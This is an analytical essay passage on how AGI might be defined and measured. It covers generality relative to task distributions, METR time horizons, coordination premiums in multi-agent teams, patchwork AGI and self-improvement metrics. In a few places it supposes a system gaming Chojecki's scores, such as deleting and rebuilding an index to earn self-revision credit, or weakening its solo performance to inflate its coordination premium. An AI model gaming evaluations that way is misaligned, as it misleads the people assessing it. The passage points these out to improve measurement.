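Even a score of 100% would not establish professional parity. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how with economic value, describing their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore get full marks while knowing no more tax law than a typical graduate. Another system might match the median professional at most office work but lose part of its auditory processing score because it has no sense of rhythm. Chojecki suggests knowledge, literacy, mathematics, vision and hearing as the closest cognitive counterparts to his generality axis. These may be useful diagnostics, but evaluators would still need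 to have professionals and the system do the same work.

### Whether generality exists only relative to a set of tasks

All of these definitions depend on somebody's choice of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that no system is general in itself. A system can only be general relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a specification of which tasks can come up and how often. The argument runs roughly as follows:

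1. A claim about a system's competence needs a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tools.
2. AGI consists of conditions on performance over that distribution. The breadth condition, for example, is that on a randomly drawn task the system reaches a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the allowed failure rate.
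3. Any realistic system performs better on some tasks than on others.
4. Changing how often different tasks come up can therefore turn a pass into a fail.
5. So the statement "this system is AGI" is undefined until someone specifies the distribution.

Majumdar's definition is itself a set of gates, with nine compulsory conditions that include adapting to new tasks, combining skills, using tools and knowing how likely one is to succeed. The tool condition requires that access to tools raise a system's average performance by a fixed margin. Oddly, this means a system that already scores 0.99 without tools can't qualify if the margin is 0.05.

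The third premise is hard to dispute. The fourth is true, but Majumdar proves it by comparing two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly, and putting the pass mark between them. The same method would show that an excellent doctor is incompetent relative to a world where all work is piano tuning. The proof doesn't show that reasonable choices of tasks would give different verdicts.

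The fourth premise also does not apply to a system that passes everything. Majumdar proves that for a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. The paper presents this as a reason no distribution-independent AGI can exist, but it also implies that a system with a high enough worst score passes under every weighting. If a system's worst score on 100 tasks is 0.92, its average is at least 0.92 however often each task comes up.

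One argument for requiring parity in all families is that the verdict then doesn't depend on how the families are weighted. Chojecki lets evaluators choose different weights for particular applications. A system that covers all 20 families has a raw generality of 1 under any weights. A system that covers 18 can get almost any score, such as 0.90 with equal weights or 0.50 if the two failed families carry half the weight. The verdict still depends on which tasks are on the list, however. Majumdar objects that worst-case standards are unstable because a single new task designed to defeat the system can overturn the verdict.

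Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's AGI status, but the proof only covers changes larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose a definition allows 5% failures and a system succeeds on 98% of tasks. If one in a hundred draws now goes to a task that it always fails, its success rate falls to about 97%, and it still passes. A tiny change can only make a system fail if it was already close to the threshold, as with any exam. The proof of the theorem against universal robustness is similarly limited, because it only works if the allowed failure rate is zero.

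Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can always tell from a system's description whether it is AGI, and that a system can't reliably certify itself either. Under the theorem, no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever. A battery has a finite number of tasks with limits on time and cost, so evaluators can run the system and observe the results instead of predicting them from a description.

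The remaining point of the argument is that anyone who claims AGI should say which tasks they mean. Chojecki already does this, because his battery specifies all four things in Majumdar's first premise. A careful evaluator would report that a system reached AAI-4 on a particular version of a particular battery.

Morris and colleagues propose that a system can count as general "for practical purposes" if it passes most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that the testers add. It might still fail some untested task, but as testing continues, the remaining failures should become too specialised or unusual to matter. Refuting a claim of generality is much easier than proving one, since a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

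I think this reply succeeds when the battery is broad and the testers are hostile, but not for every battery. Tasks that are rare in a test can be common in somebody's job. If 3% of a battery is medical, a system could fail every medical task and still do well overall, so a hospital could not rely on the overall score.

### Whether full AGI needs a body

Physical work is the largest group of tasks that a battery can leave out. Morris and colleagues think that being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system might need physical experience to become good at some cognitive tasks, so a body could be needed to reach AGI without being part of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators.

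Other researchers have required more of AGI. Morris and colleagues recount that Gary Marcus proposed five tests. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which a chatbot could not do even if it could recite every recipe.

Chojecki exempts software from the embodiment axis. For robots, the raw result is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the robot's success rate on real tasks, a safety score, and the agreement between its success rates in simulation and in reality. A low value for any of them lowers the result.

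The safety score starts at 1 and falls with the number of incidents per 100 hours, weighted by severity. By default, a near miss has a weight of 0.25, a minor incident 1 and a major incident 5. A minor incident could be an unplanned contact, or property damage too small to report. Any critical incident reduces the score to zero.

Suppose a robot works for 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, and bumps into a shelf once. That is 0.2 minor incidents per 100 hours, so its safety score is 0.80. If its success rate and agreement score are both 0.95, its embodiment result is the cube root of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or just under 0.90. With anchors of 0 and 1, it narrowly fails the AAI-4 threshold, although it meets the separate 500-hour safety requirement and most warehouses would be happy with a human worker who had the same record.

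The defaults also seem to conflict at a lower level. An AAI-2 robot is allowed one minor incident per 100 hours, but that rate gives it a safety score of zero and therefore an embodiment result of zero, when AAI-2 requires 0.60. Chojecki calls the numbers in his robotics section illustrative, and evaluators would have to fix this conflict before using them.

A robot that has to be safer than many people can therefore qualify as full AGI, but so can software that does no physical work, which can claim parity in "all" families only because the evaluators included no physical ones. Chojecki lists optional embodiment among the threats to the validity of his tests, because purely digital agents can avoid physical difficulties, and he recommends that evaluators report results both with and without the embodiment axis.

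A common argument against requiring a body is that people who are paralysed are no less intelligent. This argument suits Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by cognitive abilities. It helps Chojecki less because he defines AGI by results, and being unable to fix a pipe is a gap in results whatever the reason. Many professions also mix physical and mental work. A doctor examines patients and a structural engineer visits the site, so software could match both on every desk task and still be unable to do either job alone.

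## Planning long projects and orchestrating teams

Someone who can do every task in a profession may still be unable to run a month-long project, where most decisions depend on earlier ones and there is too much work for one person. Chojecki sets separate gates for planning and teamwork. A full AGI must score at least 0.90 on planning and at least 0.70 on sociality, his axis for teamwork.

### How the planning axis counts depth

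The raw planning result is

P = average over all tasks of min(d / D, 1)

where d is the depth of the plan that the system completes on a task and D is a target depth that the evaluators choose for the suite. Depth counts only steps that depend on one another. Painting four walls has a depth of one, because the painter can start anywhere, while laying a foundation, building a wall on it and painting that wall has a depth of three. If D is 20 and a system completes a chain of 18 steps on every task, its raw result is 0.90.

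Chojecki defines d in two incompatible ways. Where he lists what evaluators should extract from the logs, it is the length of the longest chain of prerequisite actions that the system executed. Where he defines the axis, it is the smallest depth at which the system solves the task. Suppose a task needs at least 10 dependent steps, D is still 20, and three systems attempt it:

- System A executes 18 dependent steps and delivers a program that doesn't run. It scores 0.90 if evaluators count executed chains and 0 if they count only solved tasks.
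- System B solves the task in 10 steps and scores 0.50 either way.
- System C always takes 20 steps to solve it, half of them unnecessary, and scores 1.00 either way.

Counting only solved tasks fixes the problem with System A, but System C still beats System B because it is inefficient. Chojecki also wants evaluators to credit partial plans, which is reasonable for a month-long project, but they would then have to decide how much credit a failed attempt should get.

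Evaluators could fix most of this by first working out the shortest chain of steps each task requires, then crediting only the steps whose results they have checked. Chojecki suggests something similar for tasks without an obvious hierarchy. Evaluators would also need enough tasks that require many steps, because if every task required only 10, no efficient system could score above 0.50 before calibration. They would also have to define a step, since an agent can write, run and correct a program in one long command or thirty short ones.

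### Compounding errors

Long plans are difficult partly because errors accumulate over the steps, just as they do when a system has to pass every task in a long list. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes only 37% of 100-step plans. To complete 90% of them, it needs 99.9% reliability per step. Even at that reliability, it completes only 37% of 1,000-step plans.

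Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes about 90% of 100-step plans. An agent's ability to check its work can therefore matter as much as its accuracy on the first try.

Because of this arithmetic, the choice between the two definitions of depth can change whether a system passes, even for honest attempts. Suppose every task is a 100-step chain, D is 100, the anchors are 0 and 1, and a system gets each step right 99.8% of the time without any recovery. It finishes 82% of its projects, so it scores 0.82 and fails if evaluators count only finished projects. It passes the gate if they count the steps completed before its first mistake, because it averages about 91 out of 100.

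### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, a better-tested method that doesn't require counting steps. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives an AI model a set of tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

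The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a typical task that takes people two hours.

METR treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because many people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This is close to what Chojecki means by depth.

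When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page, gives these later values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
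|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Companies have released stronger models since then, so the table is a record of early 2026 rather than a guide to the current limit.

If a model made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table it is between a tenth and a fifth. One likely reason for the larger gap is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore come from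 tasks the model can't do, and more careful work on each step might not help with those.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a warning it added in May 2026 alongside its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model can already do most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, about 5 to 61 hours, already reflects some of this uncertainty.

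The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger suite, and the new values generally fell within the old intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but the intervals are too wide for it to be a demanding test. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

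In November 2026, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. On another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

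These results matter for the planning gate because a large part of planning is deciding what is worth doing. Chojecki's formula measures how far a system gets along a chain of steps. A system could choose the wrong 100-step project and complete it perfectly, and only the scoring rule for that task could reveal the mistake.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI has much shorter horizons in real work than METR's chart implies. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. The tasks that employees choose to give an AI also aren't a random sample of their work.

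But METR itself expects a gap of this kind. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Its human completion times are also closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

So a time horizon would be only indirect evidence about the planning gate. If a month-long project like Chojecki's ProjForge occupied one engineer full time, it would take roughly 170 hours, about ten times the length at which METR's warning starts to apply. An employer would also want a success rate much higher than 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

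### The coordination premium

On the sociality axis, Chojecki calls the benefit of using several agents instead of one the coordination premium. Both arrangements get the same tools and the same total budget of time, calls to outside services, and tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For each task, the premium is

s = (best team score − solo score) / (1 − solo score)

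or zero if the team does no better. The denominator is the room for improvement that the solo agent leaves. The evaluators average s over all tasks and multiply the result by 1 minus a deadlock penalty. Before calibration, this gives:

- A system that scores 0.60 alone and 0.90 as a team has a premium of 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. A deadlock penalty of 10% reduces this to 0.675.
- A system that scores 0.95 alone and 0.97 as a team has a premium of 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.40.
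- A system that scores 1.00 alone can't improve, so its premium is zero.

With anchors of 0 and 1, the mediocre solo agent passes the gate if its team avoids deadlock, and the perfect solo agent fails. Other anchors could change whether the first two systems pass, but the perfect solo agent would still fail unless the evaluators set the lower anchor below zero. Its score of zero on this axis would also make its composite index zero.

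The deadlock penalty starts with the share of team runs that end in an unresolved conflict or go three turns in a row without a new, verified action. Evaluators then add a quarter of the share of runs with too much chatter and a quarter of the share in which agents keep repeating nearly identical messages or commands.

The default limit on chatter seems to be a mistake. Chojecki sets it at the median communication per action when the system works alone. An agent working alone has no other agent to message, so unless evaluators count its notes to itself, the limit is zero and every team that exchanges a message exceeds it. The penalty would then be at least 25%, and a team would need a premium of at least about 0.93 to have 0.70 after the penalty.

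Random variation pushes the result in the other direction, because evaluators compare one solo score with the best of several team sizes and replace negative premiums with zero. If a system's true score is 0.95 with any number of agents, but one team size happens to score 0.97 in the tests, the measured premium for that task is 0.40. To avoid this, evaluators could choose the team size on practice runs and measure the premium on new ones.

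### Management ability or weakness alone

The coordination premium depends as much on how badly a system does alone as on how well it manages a team. Suppose a company takes the system that scores 0.95 alone and 0.97 as a team, and redesigns it so that a single agent scores only 0.60, without changing the team's score. The premium rises from 0.40 to 0.93, and the system now passes easily, although the team's work is no better. The fixed budget doesn't prevent this, because Chojecki takes the solo score from the same system, limited to one agent.

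The axis is defensible, but the gate tests coordination only if the evaluators choose projects too big for any single agent, such as building an airport. Nobody expects one agent to be nearly perfect at such a project, so there is plenty of room for improvement, and a system has to coordinate well to use it. The description of AAI-4 doesn't tell evaluators to choose projects of this size.

Teams are also often faster. Ten agents might produce the same report as one agent in a tenth of the time. Chojecki includes time in the fixed budget, but he doesn't specify whether he means calendar time or the agents' total working hours. With a calendar deadline, the single agent might finish only a tenth of the report, so the team would have a large premium. If evaluators add up the agents' hours, the premium could be zero.

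It is also unclear whether anyone would test a system's ability to lead people. The description of AAI-4 mentions teams of people, but Chojecki's formula only compares different numbers of agents or roles within the system, and his MultiCrew suite makes human collaborators optional. A system could therefore qualify as a full AGI without ever working with a person who misunderstood an instruction or disagreed with the plan.

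A more direct test of management would have an experienced project manager, and then the AI system, lead the same group of agents or people, and compare the results. The test would work even for a system whose solo work was perfect, and doing worse solo work wouldn't help a system pass.

### Experiments on a fixed budget

Chojecki is right to hold the budget fixed, because teams of agents tend to use much more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Anthropic that agents used 15 times as many tokens. If a team uses 15 times the budget of a single agent and beats it, the extra computing power may be the only reason. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) therefore applies the same rules for tools, answers, scoring and token counting to single agents and teams.

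Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these controlled comparisons. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget, in 260 configurations. Relative to a single agent, the results varied enormously:

- On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better.
- On web browsing, a team whose members communicated directly did 9.2% better.
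- On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%.

Errors spread most when agents worked separately and the system combined their results without checking them. Kim and colleagues estimate that such teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work first. Adding agents also tended to make things worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The 45% figure is only a rough guide because their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing.

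These findings create a problem for Chojecki's gates, because his planning and sociality axes require opposite kinds of task. Planning tasks should consist of long chains of dependent steps, but teams did worst on such tasks. A task where the team doesn't help contributes zero to the premium. If tasks like that carry half the weight in a battery, the average premium can't exceed 0.50, however well the system coordinates on the others. Evaluators would have to use separate tasks for the two axes or set the upper anchor for sociality quite low.

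Even Kim and colleagues' best result might not be enough. If a single agent scores 0.40 and a team does 80.8% better, the team scores 0.72, a premium of only 0.54. A full AGI working alone should also be much better than these single agents, so it would have less to gain from a team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. They fixed the number of tokens available for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate answered 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens.

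There were exceptions even at 500 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66% on one set of questions as a team and 60% alone. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting did not reliably control how much reasoning it produced. A single agent's visible reasoning tended to stop well short of the budget, while a team produced more under the same setting because it called the model several times. An evaluator who trusted the setting could credit teamwork for a gain that came from extra reasoning.

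Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single agent:

1. One agent sees the full context C, while team members rely on messages M that other agents have produced from C.
2. By the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, M can't contain more information about the correct answer than C does.
3. The single agent could always write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would.
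4. So the best possible single agent makes no more errors than the best possible team.

The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Tran and Kiela point out that real models don't, particularly when the context is long or noisy, and that a team may then do better by filtering and checking the material. The argument also covers only what information is available and leaves out the effort of using it. The statement of a maths problem determines the answer, but someone still has to work it out. And if team members look things up in different places, their messages contain facts that weren't in the original context, so the argument's second step no longer holds.

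A coordinator can read only a limited amount from its team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this limit as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of the message each one sends, and W is the most the coordinator can read. If 50 agents each send 4,000 tokens, the coordinator needs room for 200,000 tokens, plus room for its own reasoning. Beyond this limit, adding agents can dilute the useful information. Agents that fail in the same ways also add little, which is a particular concern for teams of copies of one model.

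### The port of Bun

The controlled experiments used fairly small tasks. A much larger one was the 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the port among the things AI can already do at high cost, and says that the codebase had 500,000 lines and the work took less than two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, which no programmer could write by hand.

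The port is impressive evidence that agents can finish very large jobs, but weaker evidence for the planning and sociality gates. The old program already specifies what the new one should do, and programmers can run both to check whether they behave the same way. Much of the work also divides into files that different agents can translate at the same time. By METR's standard, the port is at least partly a large number of short tasks, although making the translated parts work together is harder to divide.

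The port also can't be used to measure a coordination premium, because no single agent attempted the same job on the same budget. One agent might have written equally good code over several months. If one engineer divided the job among about fifty agent workflows, decided what each should do and stepped in when they got stuck, the engineer did part of the orchestration. For AAI-4, the system would have to do that part itself.

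### What counts as one system

Evaluators could apply the gates to a model alone, to a model with its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), or to a whole population of agents. This choice can affect whether a system passes. For example, the forgetful system with the diary would fail the memory gate if evaluators tested the model alone, but it might pass if they counted the diary as part of its harness.

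METR tests a model together with a harness, so its time horizons describe particular combinations of the two. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the harness before the main test. Kim and colleagues define an agent system more broadly, as a set of agents, the environment they share, the way they communicate, and the policy that coordinates them. They count a system as a single agent if one instance of a model controls one continuous loop of reasoning and action, even if it uses tools and reviews its own work.

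A model with its harness seems the best unit for a results-based definition. It is what customers use, and evaluators can freeze a copy, track its spending and repeat its runs. But a harness can contain a lot of human expertise. If a company's accountants write detailed instructions for every kind of tax return, the model and harness together may match professionals even though the model has little tax knowledge. Chojecki's maintenance test prohibits human repairs while it runs, but not expert instructions written beforehand.

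Chojecki also does not specify how many agents a system may use when evaluators measure the other axes. A company could use fifty agents to reach parity with professionals and one agent to show low costs, even if no single configuration did both. To prevent this, evaluators should choose one configuration before testing and use it for every gate, except in the solo runs that the coordination premium requires.

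### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that the first AGI might be a population of agents. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Individual models have uneven skills, and a business will often prefer a cheap specialised agent to an expensive general one. Companies will therefore deploy many agents with different skills and tools. As common communication standards make it easier for these agents to find one another and pass on work, the network might become able to do everything people routinely do, even if no single agent could.

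Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of agents can have an ability that no member has alone, and give the example of producing a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

But the example may only show that each agent lacks some of the tools. If one agent could search, read documents and run code, it might write the report alone. Measuring Chojecki's coordination premium would show this, because the solo agent and the team must have the same tools. The hypothesis is more convincing where the agents differ in skills and not just in tools, or where using specialists is much cheaper. Some specialisation of this kind seems likely, but the idea that specialists could together cover all human tasks before a single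 general system does is much more speculative.

Another objection is that the hypothesis could be trivially true, because people already work with AI agents and together they can do everything that people can do. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial, but reply that the extent of the participation matters. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs, the network would still qualify in a weaker sense.

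This is a sensible condition, but it conflicts with their own description of a mature agent economy, in which people's main role is "orchestration and verification". A network that people orchestrate doesn't meet the condition. It also wouldn't pass Chojecki's sociality gate as intended, since the system is supposed to lead the team.

A patchwork AGI could also be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues think it might have no clear moment of arrival, because skills could accumulate gradually. However, a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network much more capable. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents appear.

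Those are signs to monitor, but they don't set a pass mark. Chojecki's tests need a system with a clear boundary, because evaluators have to freeze a copy for comparison, set a total budget, and make sure nobody repairs anything during the maintenance test. In an open network, companies add, update and withdraw agents every day, and no one controls all of them. Evaluators could select some agents, give them an orchestrator and test that group. But they would then have built their own system, and they couldn't infer from its score whether the network could organise itself equally well without their help.

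## Sustained self-improvement

Chojecki requires a full AGI to keep improving, and he tests for this with both the self-revision axis and the self-improvement coefficient κ. A system could pass the parity, planning and sociality gates in one round of tests and never change afterwards. Continued improvement is his most unusual requirement, because definitions such as the one in OpenAI's Charter would accept a system that never gets better.

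### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four things:

- Learning on the job: an assistant finds out that a client wants invoices in euros, and remembers it next month.
- Revising its own tools and workflow: the assistant writes a script that checks every invoice before it goes out.
- Automating AI research: a system designs, trains and tests better AI models, which may include its own successors.
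- Improvement that speeds itself up: each gain makes the next one come sooner or cost less.

A system can do some of these without the others. For example, it could do all the work of an AI laboratory while progress slowed, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the system's ability to find them.

The fourth kind comes in degrees. Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year. Genewein and colleagues explain that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, where the percentage rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. They expect real-world frictions to flatten the curve into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

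Everyone learns on the job, and most people improve their tools, as when an accountant builds a better spreadsheet. Very few people do AI research, and those who do improve machines, not their own brains. No individual keeps learning faster and faster, and most people's progress in a skill slows after the first few years. Humanity as a whole might be an example of the fourth kind, but employers don't compare job applicants with humanity as a whole.

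"Human-level" therefore implies learning on the job and probably some revision of tools, but not the other two. AI research is a profession, so evaluators may include it as a task family. If they do, parity in all families already requires a system to do AI research as well as the median AI researcher, though even that wouldn't imply acceleration.

Self-improvement is recursive when the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further improvements. This does not require a program that edits its own code, though the word "recursive" can suggest one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a recursive loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together.

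### Whether AGI should include self-improvement

In his December paper, Chojecki objects that benchmarks measure a system at a single moment, while progress towards AGI is mainly about improvement over time. The best argument for his self-improvement requirement is probably that jobs change. A system that can't keep learning might match tax advisers on the day of the test but be useless to their clients three years later.

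But this argument supports a requirement to learn, not to keep scoring higher. A tax adviser who studies the new rules every year, and so stays exactly as good as her colleagues, is doing her job. Her score on a fixed set of tests wouldn't rise, so her κ would be zero.

AI that improves itself would plausibly affect society far more than AI that doesn't. That is a reason to measure self-improvement, but evaluators can do so without making it part of the definition of AGI.

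Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which they define as AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. They say it could arrive before or after AGI. This distinction fits their standard for AGI, a well-educated adult, since most well-educated adults couldn't train a language model.

Hendrycks and colleagues do include learning on the job, under long-term memory storage. One of their sample tasks asks a system to format a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Companies often work around a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very large amount of text to read at once, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for memory because it is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

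Defining Recursive AI separately from AGI also leaves open whether AGI will improve itself and which of the two will come first. If self-improvement were part of the definition of AGI, "AGI will improve itself" would be true whatever the machines turned out to be like. Under separate definitions, a system that excelled at AI research but was very bad at law would be Recursive AI but not AGI. A system that matched the median professional at everything except AI research might be AGI and still need people to build its successor.

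This mostly favours leaving self-improvement out of the definition. Chojecki's case for including it is stronger if the definition is meant to mark the point at which AI no longer needs people, and his scale does measure autonomy. Even then, the gate's value depends on how well its test measures self-improvement.

### The self-revision axis

The self-revision axis counts changes that a system makes to its own model, policy or workflow without human-labelled data. For each change, the evaluators test the system before and after on the same held-out tasks, with the same budget. They also test a frozen copy both times, to remove gains that have other causes. The gain is

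ΔC = (system after − system before) − (frozen copy after − frozen copy before)

The evaluators then multiply the gain by an autonomy factor ρ (rho), which by default is the average of three numbers:

- 1 if the system proposed the change itself, and 0 if a person specified it;
- the share of the edits that the system applied automatically;
- the share of the acceptance checks that ran without human judgement.

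The score is the sum of the results for all changes in a reporting window, divided by a scaling number Z and capped at 1.

In Chojecki's example, an agent builds a new index for its documents. The share of retrieved items that evaluators can verify rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's share rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The gain is therefore 0.06 minus 0.02, or 0.04. The agent did nearly everything itself, so ρ is 0.9, and multiplying the gain by ρ gives 0.036. Dividing that by Z, which is 0.10, gives a raw score of 0.36. If the anchors are 0 and 1, two such changes in one window score 0.72, which passes the AAI-4 threshold of 0.60.

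Chojecki also requires an ablation, as in the expansion closure test. The held-out tasks shouldn't depend on the system's own evaluation of its work. In his paper on self-play, he considers a single model that produces work, grades it, and decides how to update itself. Such a model may only be reinforcing its own preferences. If it grades its own essays, it could learn to write essays that it scores highly, and only an outside test would show whether they were any better.

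The formula has a serious flaw because it counts harmful changes as zero when they should be negative. Suppose an agent deletes its document index, loses 0.04, rebuilds the index, and gains 0.04. If it does this twice, it scores 0.72 and passes, although it is no better than when it started. This can happen without cheating, since an agent that makes many random changes, some good and some bad, would get credit only for the good ones. Evaluators could fix this by counting losses as well as gains.

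The autonomy factor is also generous. If engineers think of every change and the system only implements them and runs the tests, ρ is still two-thirds. Chojecki also leaves Z and the length of the window to the evaluators. With Z at 0.20 instead of 0.10, the agent with two good changes scores 0.36 and fails.

### The self-improvement coefficient

The self-revision axis looks at individual changes, while κ measures the overall rate of progress:

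κ = dC / dR

Here C is the composite index, which the evaluators measure repeatedly on a fixed set of tests, and R is the total resources used so far. If a system's index rises from 0.60 to 0.66 while its operators use 5 units of resources, κ is 0.06 / 5, or 0.012 per unit.

Evaluators choose the minimum, κ*, themselves, so they could set it low enough that almost any progress would meet it. Different evaluators' choices are also hard to compare because κ depends on the unit of resources. For example, a rate of 0.012 per thousand dollars is 0.000012 per dollar.

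A larger problem is that κ doesn't measure *self*-improvement. Chojecki describes it as growth that the agent itself drives, but in his formula R includes all spending, even the operators' minutes, and C is the index regardless of what raised it. Suppose engineers wrote a patch that produced 0.05 of the 0.06 gain above. The system's own contribution would be about 0.002 per unit if it had all 5 units, but κ would still be 0.012. A system could therefore pass this gate through its engineers' work.

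Elsewhere he tells evaluators to exclude hand-written patches and count human work separately. This helps only if they exclude the patches' gains as well as their costs. If the patch cost 2 of the 5 units and they removed only that cost, κ would rise to 0.06 / 3, or 0.020. Using the frozen copy and the autonomy factor here too would be simpler.

Chojecki also varies how widely a system must improve. The definition of AAI-4 requires it to sustain κ "across domains", a later list of sufficient conditions requires only two task families, and a milestone for "AAI-4 readiness" requires three. A system could therefore apparently qualify for AAI-4 without meeting the readiness milestone. If a battery has 20 families, a system that improves only at coding and mathematics would meet the two-family condition.

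It isn't clear how to compute κ for a single family, because the composite index covers the whole battery. The raw generality result for one family is either 0 or 1, and a 0 would normally reduce the index to zero. Evaluators would probably have to use the system's average quality in the family instead.

κ doesn't test for acceleration either, since a system that gains the same small amount from every unit has a constant κ and can pass. Chojecki sketches an optional version with a test for it, though he keeps the original gates. The optional version is rather odd. To reach AAI-3, a system would need returns that are very probably constant or increasing in at least two families, while at AAI-4 its returns could fall slightly in every family.

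### Why a finished system fails

The composite index can't exceed 1, so no system can raise it at a fixed rate indefinitely. A software system that exactly meets every AAI-4 threshold in the table has an index of about 0.79, which leaves 0.21 to gain. The most advanced system in Chojecki's synthetic example has a κ of 0.012. At that rate, the AAI-4 system would reach the maximum after 0.21 / 0.012, or 17.5 units. If its owner spent one unit a week, it would have to stop improving within about four months, and it would then fail the κ gate.

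AAI-3 also requires κ to reach κ*, and AAI-2 requires κ to be above zero. A system that did everything as well as the experts but had stopped improving would therefore fall to AAI-1, the level of a language model with a few tools.

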